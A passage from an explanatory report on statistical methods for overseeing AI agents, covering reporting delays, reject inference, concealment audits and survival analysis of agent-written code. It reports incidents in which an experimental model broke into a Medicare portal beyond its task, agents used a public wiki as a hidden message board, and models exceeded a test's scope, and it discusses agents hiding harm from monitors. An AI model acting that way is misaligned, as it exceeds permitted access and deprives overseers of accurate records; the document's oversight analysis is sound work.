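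A batch's record combines the delay before harm with the reporting delay. If *f*(*t*) is the share of eventual harm that occurs in month *t* of an action's life, and *G*(*u*) is the share of harms recorded within *u* months of occurring, then

share on record by age *a* = *f*(1) × *G*(*a* − 1) + *f*(2) × *G*(*a* − 2) + … + *f*(*a*) × *G*(0).

In the invented example, January's batch had 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 new harms in its first five months. Suppose the overseer records half of each month's harms at once and the other half a month later. After three months the overseer has recorded 5 + 15 + 25 = 45 harms, although 60 have happened, so the rate appears to be 4.5% instead of 6.0%.

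Comparing two versions at equal ages can be unfair if one version's harms are recorded sooner. Suppose versions A and B do the same harm, but B keeps better logs, so the overseer records all its harms immediately. At three months, the recorded harm rate is 6.0% for B and 4.5% for A, which makes B look a third more harmful. The overseer can correct for this only by logging when each harm happened as well as when the report arrived.

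### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the Australian agency Services Australia. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures, so it got into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

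*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* dates the access to 18 June, OpenAI's detection of it to 11 August and its disclosure to 24 September, so detection took 54 of the 98 days between access and disclosure. Official accounts agree with these dates to within a day. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened in June, and the statement Gibson quotes puts the discovery in mid-August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, also gave the date of the access as 18 June.

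The fullest timeline comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time. The intrusion happened early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Bouke therefore pairs an American date for the intrusion with an Australian date for the disclosure. The true interval between the two was 97 days.

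| Step | Australian date | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
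| Albanese discloses it publicly | 24 September | 97 |

The reporting delay depends on whose records we use, and was at most 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for Services Australia and 97 for the public. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, not through routine monitoring. It had begun the review in July because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, notes that OpenAI blamed poor monitoring and alarms for its failure to notice the Hugging Face attack at the time. Without that attack, the Medicare intrusion might have stayed undetected for much longer, so an overseer shouldn't treat 54 days as a typical detection time.

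OpenAI's first report was also incomplete. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. That statement covered four Australian agencies, and by 10 October Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) was referring to OpenAI's notice about a sixth government site. Insurers set money aside for known claims that turn out larger than first reported and for claims nobody has filed yet, and an overseer needs to make the same two allowances for incidents.

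In another OpenAI incident, most of the delay came after detection. SiliconANGLE reports that on 24 May OpenAI's agents first wrote to a public wiki, which they used as a message board. Visits from OpenAI's network, apparently by a person, began on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day, so someone at the company probably knew within four weeks. Yet Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, was still reporting on the company's silence on 7 September, 11 weeks after those visits began. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in research publications. Better monitoring would have shortened the Medicare delay, but here OpenAI needed a rule on what to disclose and when.

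Detection can be much faster when someone is checking a defined test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, began a cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope, so the delay was nine days at most.

### Reporting deadlines that start at discovery

The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models both set deadlines for reporting incidents, as does California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. These deadlines run from when someone learns of the incident, not from when it happens.

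| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems once the Act's rules for them apply | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
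| SB 53, for frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |

If a 15-day rule had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. The rule would have had no effect on the first 54 days. SB 53 would probably not have covered the case anyway, because its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Its reports also go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the victim.

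A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives developers little reason to look for incidents, since they only have to report what they find. Counting from the event instead could discourage the kind of review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion, because a developer that found an old incident would already have missed the deadline. A separate duty to review logs would avoid both problems. If developers had to check each run within 30 days and report within 15 days of finding anything, the victim would hear within 45 days, provided the check worked. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 83 days to send its email.

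### Incidents missing from the incident table

Bouke's paper includes a table of the 22 incidents he reviewed. Nineteen of them have a month for both the event and its disclosure.

| Months from event to disclosure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The median gap is three months, but the true median is probably longer because of right truncation, which means that the data include only incidents disclosed before the data closed. A right-censored action is on the overseer's list with no problems recorded so far, whereas truncated incidents are missing from the list and their number is unknown.

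Bouke closed his search on 26 September 2026, and eight of the 19 incidents had become public that month. If he had stopped at the end of August, the median gap would have been two months and the longest three. The September disclosures raised the median to three months and the longest gap to 11.

Statisticians can partly correct for truncation by running the Kaplan-Meier calculation backwards, from the longest delay to the shortest. For a delay of four months, the analyst takes the incidents that happened at least four months before the search closed and became public within four months. There are 12 of these, and three took exactly four months, so the share that took less is 9/12. Multiplying such shares for every delay longer than *d* gives the estimated share of incidents that become public within *d* months:

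| Months since the event | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share disclosed | 7% | 12% | 21% | 35% | 47% | 56% | 75% | 100% |

This puts the median at about five months. The estimate is fragile because the shares for the two longest delays come from only four incidents each. Leaving out two designed experiments, which had no effects outside the test environment, raises the median to eight months. The method also assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, but OpenAI's review of old runs uncovered some long-delayed incidents at the same time. And it can't account for delays longer than any in the data, which is why the last figure is 100%. The correction gives good reason to believe that the true median exceeds three months, but it isn't reliable enough to give a particular figure.

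None of the dated incidents happened in August or September 2026. By the estimate above, only about 12% of incidents become public by the end of the month after they happen. If four incidents had happened in August, the chance that none would be in the table yet is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. The lack of recent incidents in the table is therefore not evidence that agents had become safer.

### Scaling up recent counts

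Insurers estimate claims that have arisen but nobody has filed yet, which they call "incurred but not reported". Epidemiologists similarly estimate recent infections, which they call nowcasting. Both divide the reports received so far by the share that normally arrives in that time. The chain ladder does the same for harms that have not yet happened.

Suppose an overseer's past records show that 20% of incidents are recorded by the end of the month they happen, 70% by the end of the next month, and all by the end of the month after that. At the end of June, the records look like this:

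| Month of incident | Reports by 30 June | Share normally on record | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| April | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| May | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| June | 4 | 20% | 20 |

The raw counts of incidents fell by 80% between April and June, but the estimated totals did not change. Of the estimated 80 incidents, 22 are still unreported.

The estimate for June is very sensitive to chance, since two more reports would raise it from 20 to 30. With no reports, dividing by 20% would give an estimate of zero. Insurers avoid this with the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which adds the expected number of unreported claims to those already received. If the overseer expects 20 incidents a month and expects 80% of June's to be still unreported, the estimate with no reports is 0 + 16 = 16. This estimate is more stable, but slower to show a real improvement.

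Both methods go wrong when reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose that in June the true number of incidents falls to 10, but a new monitoring tool causes 40% of them to be reported within the month. The overseer again receives four reports and again estimates 20, and so misses the improvement. A slowdown makes the estimate too low and can hide a rise in incidents. The overseer should therefore track reporting delays and note any change in monitoring, staffing or disclosure rules that could affect them.

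Scaling up also can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports. The 100% in the table means all the incidents that are eventually reported. If half of all incidents never are, the true number is 40 a month instead of 20, but the reporting delays are the same in both cases.

### Outcomes of actions that reviewers rejected

An overseer sees outcomes only for the actions it allowed, just as a lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. It resembles the problem of withdrawn actions, except that a rejected action lacks even the short record that a withdrawn one has.

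Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which reviewers reject 200. All the rejected ones are sensitive, meaning that they touch payments or permissions.

| Kind of action | Proposed | Approved | Harms among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 700 | 14 |
| Sensitive | 300 | 100 | 20 |

The approved actions have a harm rate of 34/800, or 4.25%. An overseer considering removing the review needs to know the rate for all 1,000 actions.

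Lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid using methods called reject inference. The simplest method assumes that they would have defaulted at the same rate as similar borrowers whom the lender accepted. Here, 20% of the approved sensitive actions did harm, so the 200 rejected ones would have caused 40 harms, and the overall rate would be 74/1,000, or 7.4%. This assumes that the reviewers chose at random which sensitive actions to reject. If they could recognize the riskier actions, the rejected ones were worse than the approved ones and the estimate is too low. Some lenders also check whether rejected applicants repaid a loan from someone else. An overseer could look for cases where a person later carried out a rejected action, but people probably do this mainly with the safer ones.

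Differences between reviewers can also help estimate how often the actions a strict reviewer rejects would cause harm, if the overseer assigns actions to reviewers at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 450 of 500 actions and sees 30 harms, while a strict one approves 350 of another 500 and sees 10. The lenient reviewer's 100 extra approvals account for 20 extra harms, a rate of 20%. This estimate is valid only if the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one does. The comparison provides no evidence about the 50 actions that even the lenient reviewer rejected, which may be the most dangerous.

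Random approvals give more direct evidence. Suppose the overseer picks 20 of the 200 rejected actions at random, lets them go ahead, and finds that 10 do harm. The best estimate is that 100 of the 200 would have done harm, which makes the overall rate 134/1,000, or 13.4%. Because the sample has only 20 actions, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 9% to 18%. The 7.4% from reject inference is still below it, so the reviewers must have noticed something that wasn't in the log.

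Collecting that evidence meant allowing 10 harms that the reviewers would have prevented. As with withdrawn actions, this is acceptable only when the stakes are low, so the results may not apply to high-stakes actions. Small samples also miss rare harms. If none of the 20 actions had done harm, a harm rate of up to about 14% would still have been plausible. Since the harms may take months to appear, the overseer also has to follow these actions for as long as any others.

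Computing bounds avoids both the risk and the assumptions. If none of the 200 rejected actions would have done harm, the overall rate is 3.4%, and if all of them would have, it is 23.4%. That range is often too wide to settle a decision. An overseer who assumes that the rejected actions were at least as risky as the approved sensitive ones can raise the lower bound to 7.4%. But reviewers also reject actions for being unnecessary or badly explained, and those actions may be safe.

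### Actions that hide their own results

A shop that stocks 60 loaves and sells all of them knows that demand was at least 60, but not whether it was 60 or 100. The size of its order limited what it could learn about demand. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem in computing services that run generative AI. When the operator provides too little capacity, it sees only that demand exceeded the limit.

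In their notation, *D* is the true demand and *A* the capacity. A naive learner ignores the shortages and combines historical data with the new observations it can see in full, giving the new ones a weight of *ρ*. Its estimate of average demand is

(1 − *ρ*) × E[*D*] + *ρ* × E[*D* given *D* ≤ *A*].

The second average leaves out the periods of highest demand, so the estimate is below the true average whenever shortages occur. If the operator then sets capacity to the estimate, it will see even less of the high demand.

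Suppose daily demand for loaves is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, which averages 60, and the shop stocks 60. It discards the days when demand exceeded its stock, so the days it keeps average 40. If it gives these equal weight with its old data, which average 60, it estimates demand at 50 and orders 50. It then keeps only the days with demand of 20 or 40, which average 30, so it estimates 45 and orders 45. With 45 in stock it keeps the same days as before, so the order stays at 45. The shop now turns customers away on 60% of days, up from 40% at the start. Without the old data, the order would fall from 60 to 40, then 30, then 20.

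Chen and colleagues use the shortages instead of discarding them. After each one, their system estimates how far demand exceeded capacity and counts the shortfall as a penalty. The penalty grows with consecutive shortages, so the system raises capacity until it can observe demand again. In simulations based on records from Alibaba's cloud services, this reduced service degradation by up to 50% compared with other methods. The proof that the correction is in the right direction assumes that demand follows a bell curve.

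An overseer can't simply copy this solution. The operator always knows when a shortage has occurred, whereas an overseer may not know that an outcome is hidden. For example, an agent that maintains a website might raise the threshold for error alerts because there are too many. The number of recorded errors would then fall even if the site was no more reliable. The operator can also recover the missing information by buying more capacity, which wastes some money if it isn't needed. The overseer's equivalent would often be to give the agent more freedom, which could do real damage. It is safer to log every action that changes what the overseer can measure, and to keep at least one measure that the agent can't alter, such as an independent check of the website.

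### Concealment by the agent

An agent may also hide harm deliberately. Suppose one agent does harm in 10 of 1,000 actions and hides nothing, while another does harm in 40 of 1,000 and hides 30 of those cases. Each agent's log shows 10 harmful actions, so a harm rate calculated from the logs is 1% for both.

Reweighting can't fix this, because the overseer would need to know how likely each kind of record was to go missing. Here that probability depends on the harm itself, and the log doesn't show which actions caused the hidden harm.

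Hiding harm from a monitor distorts the record. Bouke points out that if the monitor can stop the agent, hiding harm also makes a stop less likely. Actual harm can then rise while recorded harm falls.

The overseer needs evidence the agent can't control. One way to get it is to pick actions at random and investigate them using records the agent has no permission to change. If auditors checked 200 of the second agent's actions this way, they would expect to find about eight harmful ones, compared with two in the log, as long as they could recognise them.

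No audit catches everything, and this matters most when an audit finds nothing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to catch such an interaction. If a review of *n* actions finds no harm and would catch any given harm with probability *q*, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/(*n* × *q*), compared with 3/*n* for a review that catches every harm. An overseer can estimate *q* by planting known incidents in the records. If reviewers find 12 of 20, *q* is estimated at 60% and the limit rises by two-thirds. But planted incidents are probably easier to find than ones a capable agent has tried to hide, so the true limit may be higher.

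People outside the company can provide a second source of evidence. A moderator of the wiki noticed the agents' traffic in June without access to OpenAI's logs. Suppose an overseer's monitoring finds 20 harms, outsiders report 15, and five are on both lists. Monitoring caught a third of the harms outsiders reported, so if it also caught a third of all harms, there were about 60. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes the two sources miss harms independently. An agent that hides something from its overseer may well hide it from outsiders too, in which case the true number is higher than 60.

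## How long code written by AI agents lasts

Merged code is easier to track over time than most agent work, because a software project's history records who changed each line and when. Researchers have therefore applied survival analysis to it more fully than to any other agent output. Studies disagree about whether agent code lasts as long as human code, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure survival.

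### The fear that agent code is soon rewritten

Tests and reviews assess code as it stands when merged, so they are a poor guide to how hard it will be to change later. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out that a team may lose the time it saved by using an agent if it soon has to rewrite the agent's code.

They call this worry the disposable code hypothesis. It is based on a report by GitClear, a software analytics company, which examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. GitClear found that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, rose as AI coding assistants spread. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that GitClear compared the periods before and after the release of GitHub's Copilot. GitClear did not identify which lines AI had written,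 so anything else that changed in those years could also have raised churn.

Rahman and colleagues tested the hypothesis on code from identified agents. They followed 648,959 lines added to 215 open-source projects by 2,794 merged pull requests, of which five agents had written 1,467 and people had written 1,327. They tracked each line from the merge to the first later commit that changed or deleted it, and right-censored lines still unmodified on 31 December 2025. All the merges happened before August 2025, so every line had at least five months of follow-up, but newer models have since replaced the agents studied.

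### The Cox model and the hazard ratio

Rahman and colleagues could have drawn one Kaplan-Meier curve for agent lines and another for human lines. But if agents work mostly in busy projects, where all code changes quickly, their code will look short-lived whatever its quality. The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, can compare lines within the same project. In the version used here, the hazard of modification at age *t* for a line in project *r* is

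*h*(*t*) = *h*ᵣ(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ × agent + *β*₂ × log(1 + lines added) + *β*₃ × log(1 + files changed)).

"Agent" is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's. The last two terms adjust for the size of the pull request. Each project has its own baseline hazard, *h*ᵣ(*t*), which can take any shape. The hazard ratio, exp(*β*₁), is the hazard for an agent line divided by the hazard for a comparable human line of the same age in the same project. If 10 of every 1,000 unmodified human lines change in a given week, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means about 8 of every 1,000 unmodified agent lines do.

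The analyst can estimate this ratio without knowing the baseline. Whenever a line changes, the calculation compares it with all the lines in the project that reached the same age unmodified. Suppose 60 of those are agent lines and 40 are human lines, all from pull requests of the same size. If the hazard ratio were 1, the changed line would have a 60% chance of being an agent's. If the ratio were 0.83, the chance would be (60 × 0.83)/(60 × 0.83 + 40), or 55%. The estimate is the ratio that makes the observed sequence of changes most probable. A censored line counts in these comparisons until its follow-up ends, and projects with only agent code or only human code contribute nothing.

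With each pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio for modification of agent code relative to human code was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that agent code went longer before anyone modified it. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed. The difference came mainly from Copilot's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Cognition's Devin had a ratio of 0.95 and did not clearly differ from human code. Adjusting for the history and type of the files removed about a quarter of the overall difference, because agents added more of their code to files that seldom change.

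The hazard ratio of 0.83 is only an average, because the ratio fell as the code aged, from 1.01 in the first 14 days to 0.85 between then and day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. The restricted mean survival time can be compared without assuming that the ratio is constant. It is the average time that a line stays unmodified within a fixed period, which equals the area under the survival curve over that period. Within 90 days, this average was only 0.8 days longer for agent lines than for human lines, and the interval of −2.3 to 3.8 days includes zero.

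Restricted mean survival time is easier to explain than a hazard ratio, but it can make a large difference in rare harms look trivial. In the invented example, version B does 50% more harm than version A within three months, yet B averages 2.85 complete months without harm and A averages 2.90.

### Counting lines or counting changes

When Rahman and colleagues weighted each line equally instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

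The paper illustrates the effect of weighting with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody modifies. Human code looks short-lived if every line counts equally, because 91% of the 10,990 lines have changed, but it looks stable if every pull request counts equally, because only one in 100 has had its code modified. To count pull requests equally, the analyst weights each line by one divided by the number of lines its pull request added.

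Both percentages are correct. An overseer estimating how much code will need attention should probably weight by line, but one deciding whether to trust the agent's next pull request should give each pull request equal weight, because otherwise a few very large ones could determine the result.

Projects often store third-party code and automatically generated files and replace them in bulk, so these lines don't belong in a comparison of human and agent code. Rahman and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. Including them raised the share of human lines that had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share of agent lines stayed at about 23%.

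### Studies that reached other conclusions

Other researchers have followed agent code for different periods and counted different events.

| Study | Follow-up after the code was added | Event | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first study | 5 to 12 months | Any change to a line | Lasts longer when each pull request counts equally |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Any change to a line, also sorted by purpose | Similar overall, but more bug fixes |
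| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days, 1 week and 3 weeks | Any change to the lines in a commit | Less likely to survive intact |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | A verified fix to the specific change | More likely to need a fix |

Xia and Miller followed code merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They found no clear difference in how quickly agent and human lines changed overall (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but agent lines had a higher rate of changes that corrected something (1.49, 1.05 to 2.12). Within six months of the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The overall rates were similar partly because agent lines had fewer changes of other kinds, such as formatting. When a model treated these other changes as competing events, the hazard ratio for corrections was nearly the same, at 1.46.

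Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 110,000 pull requests, with those from five agents dating from June to August 2025. They found that human code lasted longer. Human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits from any of the agents, over a follow-up of at most three weeks. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agent code had no advantage in the first two weeks and a large one after 90 days, so a three-week study would have missed most of it. The shorter follow-up may explain part of the disagreement, but Popescu and colleagues also used a different unit of analysis and a different sample.

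### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much these choices matter by re-analyzing code from the same 215 projects with 88 combinations of reasonable choices. The combinations varied in how to track a line, which files to include, what to count, what qualifies as a modification, and whether to compare code across projects or only within them. Statisticians call a chart of all such results, sorted by size, a specification curve.

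Tracking code by line number recorded about twice as many modifications as tracking the line itself, because inserting one line renumbers every line below it. A manual check confirmed only 35.9% of the modifications recorded by line number, compared with 98.7% of those recorded by tracking the line itself.

Half of the 88 analyses concern the four agents that developers usually supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of these 44 analyses, so the finding that code from these agents lasts longer is fairly robust. Copilot accounts for most of the effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.65 within projects.

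The other 44 analyses concern Devin, and their conclusion depended mainly on how Rahman and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. The table below covers the 22 that compare Devin's code with human code across projects.

| How the analysis treats related lines | Devin code changes sooner | No clear difference | Devin code lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
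| Lines in one pull request are related | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Lines in one project are related | 3 | 18 | 1 |

Three of the 22 analyses gave a "sooner" result, which could easily be chance. When the labels marking pull requests as Devin's or human were shuffled 500 times and all the analyses repeated each time, about 35% of the shuffles produced at least three such results. None of the 22 analyses found a difference when they compared code only within projects and allowed for related lines. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of code change at the same rate, because only 31 projects contained both. The comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

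### Why related lines count for less

One commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate events would. With each line weighted equally across projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. Treating the lines as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which would be strong evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. The interval widens to 0.43 to 1.89 if lines in the same project are related, so Devin's code could last either longer or shorter.

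The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, rose from 0.008 to 0.38 on the logarithmic scale. It shrinks with the square root of the number of independent records, so the 466,390 lines in this comparison provided as much information as about 200 independent lines (466,390 × (0.008/0.38)²).

An overseer of other kinds of agent work can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent carries out 50 plans of 20 actions each, and in each plan either every action does harm or none does. If five plans do harm, then 100 of the 1,000 actions do harm, a rate of 10%. Treating the actions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%, but treating the 50 plans as the independent units widens it to about 2% to 18%.

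Clustered standard errors allow for such groups by adding up the errors within each group before measuring how much the totals vary. The analyst can also draw whole projects at random, with repeats, until there are as many as before, and then recalculate the hazard ratio. After this has been repeated several hundred times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both methods become unreliable when there are only a few groups.

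The overseer has to choose groups large enough to contain all the records that could fail together. In Devin's case, grouping by pull request still left nine "sooner" results, because it didn't account for links between pull requests in the same project. Projects can also differ widely. In one, 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of human lines had changed. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

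### A longer observation window that changed the sample

Rahman and colleagues also tried requiring at least eight months of follow-up instead of five. With each line weighted equally across projects, Devin's hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70, and "sooner" results rose from three to eight of the 22 analyses after allowing for related lines. An overseer might conclude that problems in Devin's code take more than five months to appear.

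But the new requirement excluded 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, which contained 61.7% of its lines, because they were too recent. To separate the effect of this exclusion from that of the longer follow-up, the researchers excluded the same pull requests but followed the rest for only 150 days. The ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the longer follow-up, so the change in the sample caused nearly all of the rise.

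Much of it came from a single pull request, which had added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's code in the data. Only 4.8% of those lines had changed. Removing that pull request alone raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. To learn what longer follow-up adds, an overseer should therefore keep the same actions in both calculations and change only when follow-up ends.

### Why a modified line is not a harmful one

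Developers change code for many reasons, such as adding features or satisfying a formatting rule. Rahman and colleagues describe one commit that restyled 128 lines written by Devin so that an automatic check would pass. The edit left the code's structure unchanged in 111 of those lines. Across all the code they studied, 18.8% of edits to a line's content changed only whitespace.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of agent pull requests needed a later fix, but the rate would have been 22.9% if they had counted every fix that touched one of the same files. Under the stricter definition, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a verified fix over a shared period, and within the same projects the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar 30-day design to their own data but counted any modification. The odds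 of modification were 0.86 times as high for agents, with no clear difference from people, so agent code can need more repairs without changing more often.

It is still uncertain whether agent code needs more bug fixes than human code. In the re-analysis, about 24% of the commits that modified code fixed a defect, whether Devin, the supervised agents or people had written the code. Re-running Xia and Miller's method on the same data gave a hazard ratio for corrections of 0.68 when keyword rules sorted the commits and 1.37 when language models did, but neither differed clearly from 1. The keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while Xia and Miller's own classifier had done much better in a check of 100 commits. The 1.37 is therefore probably the fairer figure to compare with their 1.49, and the two are compatible.

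Which event a study counts also affects who seems to do the repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the verified fixes to it. Rahman and colleagues counted all commits that modified agent code, and found that people made 87.7% of them. Both can be true if agents often correct their own recent mistakes while people do most of the other maintenance.

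An unmodified line isn't necessarily safe either, since it may contain a fault that nobody has found or belong to a feature that nobody uses. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each commit and found that agents introduced serious warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code. A line with such a weakness counts as a success in a survival curve until somebody changes it.

### A checklist for other agent work

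Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations for studies of agent code. Their conclusions about Devin depended most on their choices of weighting, comparison group, error calculation and follow-up. In other kinds of work, the comparison group may be the hardest to get right. If a company gives an agent all the simple refunds and its staff all the disputed ones, no adjustment can show how the agent would have handled the disputes. The right-hand column below adapts each recommendation to work such as refunds, messages or system changes.

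| Choice | For agent code | For other agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow the line itself, not its line number | Give each action a permanent identifier that survives edits and transfers |
| Weighting | Remove generated files, and report results per line and per pull request | Remove automatic repeats, and report results per action and per task |
| Event | Report modifications by type | Separate harm from routine corrections and cosmetic edits |
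| Cause | Check automatic labels against human ones | Have people label a sample of incidents before relying on an AI's labels |
| Comparison | Compare code within the same project | Compare work for the same customer or team, and report how many have both agent and human work |
| Uncertainty | Group related lines by project | Group actions that could fail together |
| Follow-up | State the observation window and which code it excludes | Test a longer window on the same set of actions |
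| Repair | State how the study identifies who made each change | Record whether a person or an agent made each repair |
| Timing | Check whether the hazard ratio changes with age | Report early and late harm separately, using periods chosen in advance |
| Reporting | Publish a specification curve | Publish the result under every reasonable combination of choices |

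## Predicting late outcomes from early signs and short tests

When harm may take five months to appear, an overseer can try to predict it from a sign that shows up in the first week, such as a monitoring alert. The overseer can also test an agent on short tasks and extrapolate the results to long ones. Both methods assume that the early measurement relates to the late outcome in the same way for a new agent as for earlier ones. If it doesn't, the prediction can even be the opposite of what happens.

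### When an early measurement can replace a late one

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate gives the right answer about a medical treatment. The surrogate has to predict the outcome. And once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, the second condition is

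Pr(*Y* given *S* and *Z*) = Pr(*Y* given *S*).

For an agent, *Z* could be its version, *S* whether an action triggered an alert in its first week, and *Y* whether the action did harm within five months. The condition holds if actions that triggered an alert are equally likely to do harm whichever version took them, and the same is true of actions that didn't. The versions' rates of harm can then differ only because their actions trigger alerts at different rates.

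A strong correlation between alerts and harm doesn't guarantee this. Alerts could predict harm well within each version even if, among actions that triggered no alert, one version did twice as much harm as the other.

### The surrogate index

A single sign seldom captures every way an action can go wrong. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combine several signs into a "surrogate index". Their three-step method needs old records that include both the early signs and the final outcomes, and a new experiment that has only the early signs so far.

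1. In the old records, estimate the average final outcome for each combination of early signs.
2. Give each case in the new experiment the outcome predicted by its own early signs. This prediction is the index.
3. Compare the average index between the groups in the experiment.

Suppose an overseer has complete records for 1,000 actions by version A and one month of records for 1,000 actions by a new version C. The two early signs are an alert in the first week and rework by a colleague in the first month.

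| Early signs | A's actions | A's harms by month five | Harm rate | C's actions | C's predicted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 28 | 4% | 850 | 34 |
| Alert only | 150 | 24 | 16% | 75 | 12 |
| Rework only | 100 | 18 | 18% | 50 | 9 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 60% | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 70 |

The index predicts a final harm rate of 7% for C, three percentage points below A's, four months before the outcomes are complete.

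The result depends on three assumptions. The overseer must have assigned tasks to the versions at random, or adjusted for differences between the tasks each version received. Prentice's condition must hold for the two signs together. The harm rates in the old records must also still apply. Suppose C's faults are subtler than A's, so that 8% of its actions with neither sign do harm instead of 4%. C then causes 34 more harms than predicted, which brings its final rate to 10.4%, so it was not the improvement it appeared to be.

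Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a California job-training experiment that assigned welfare recipients at random. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using only employment in the first year and a half. The standard error was 35% smaller than using the nine-year outcomes directly would have given, because the index leaves out much of the later variation unrelated to the programme. They could confirm that a year and a half was long enough only because the nine-year records already existed, whereas an analyst working at the time would have had to assume it.

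### Missed payments as stages on the way to default

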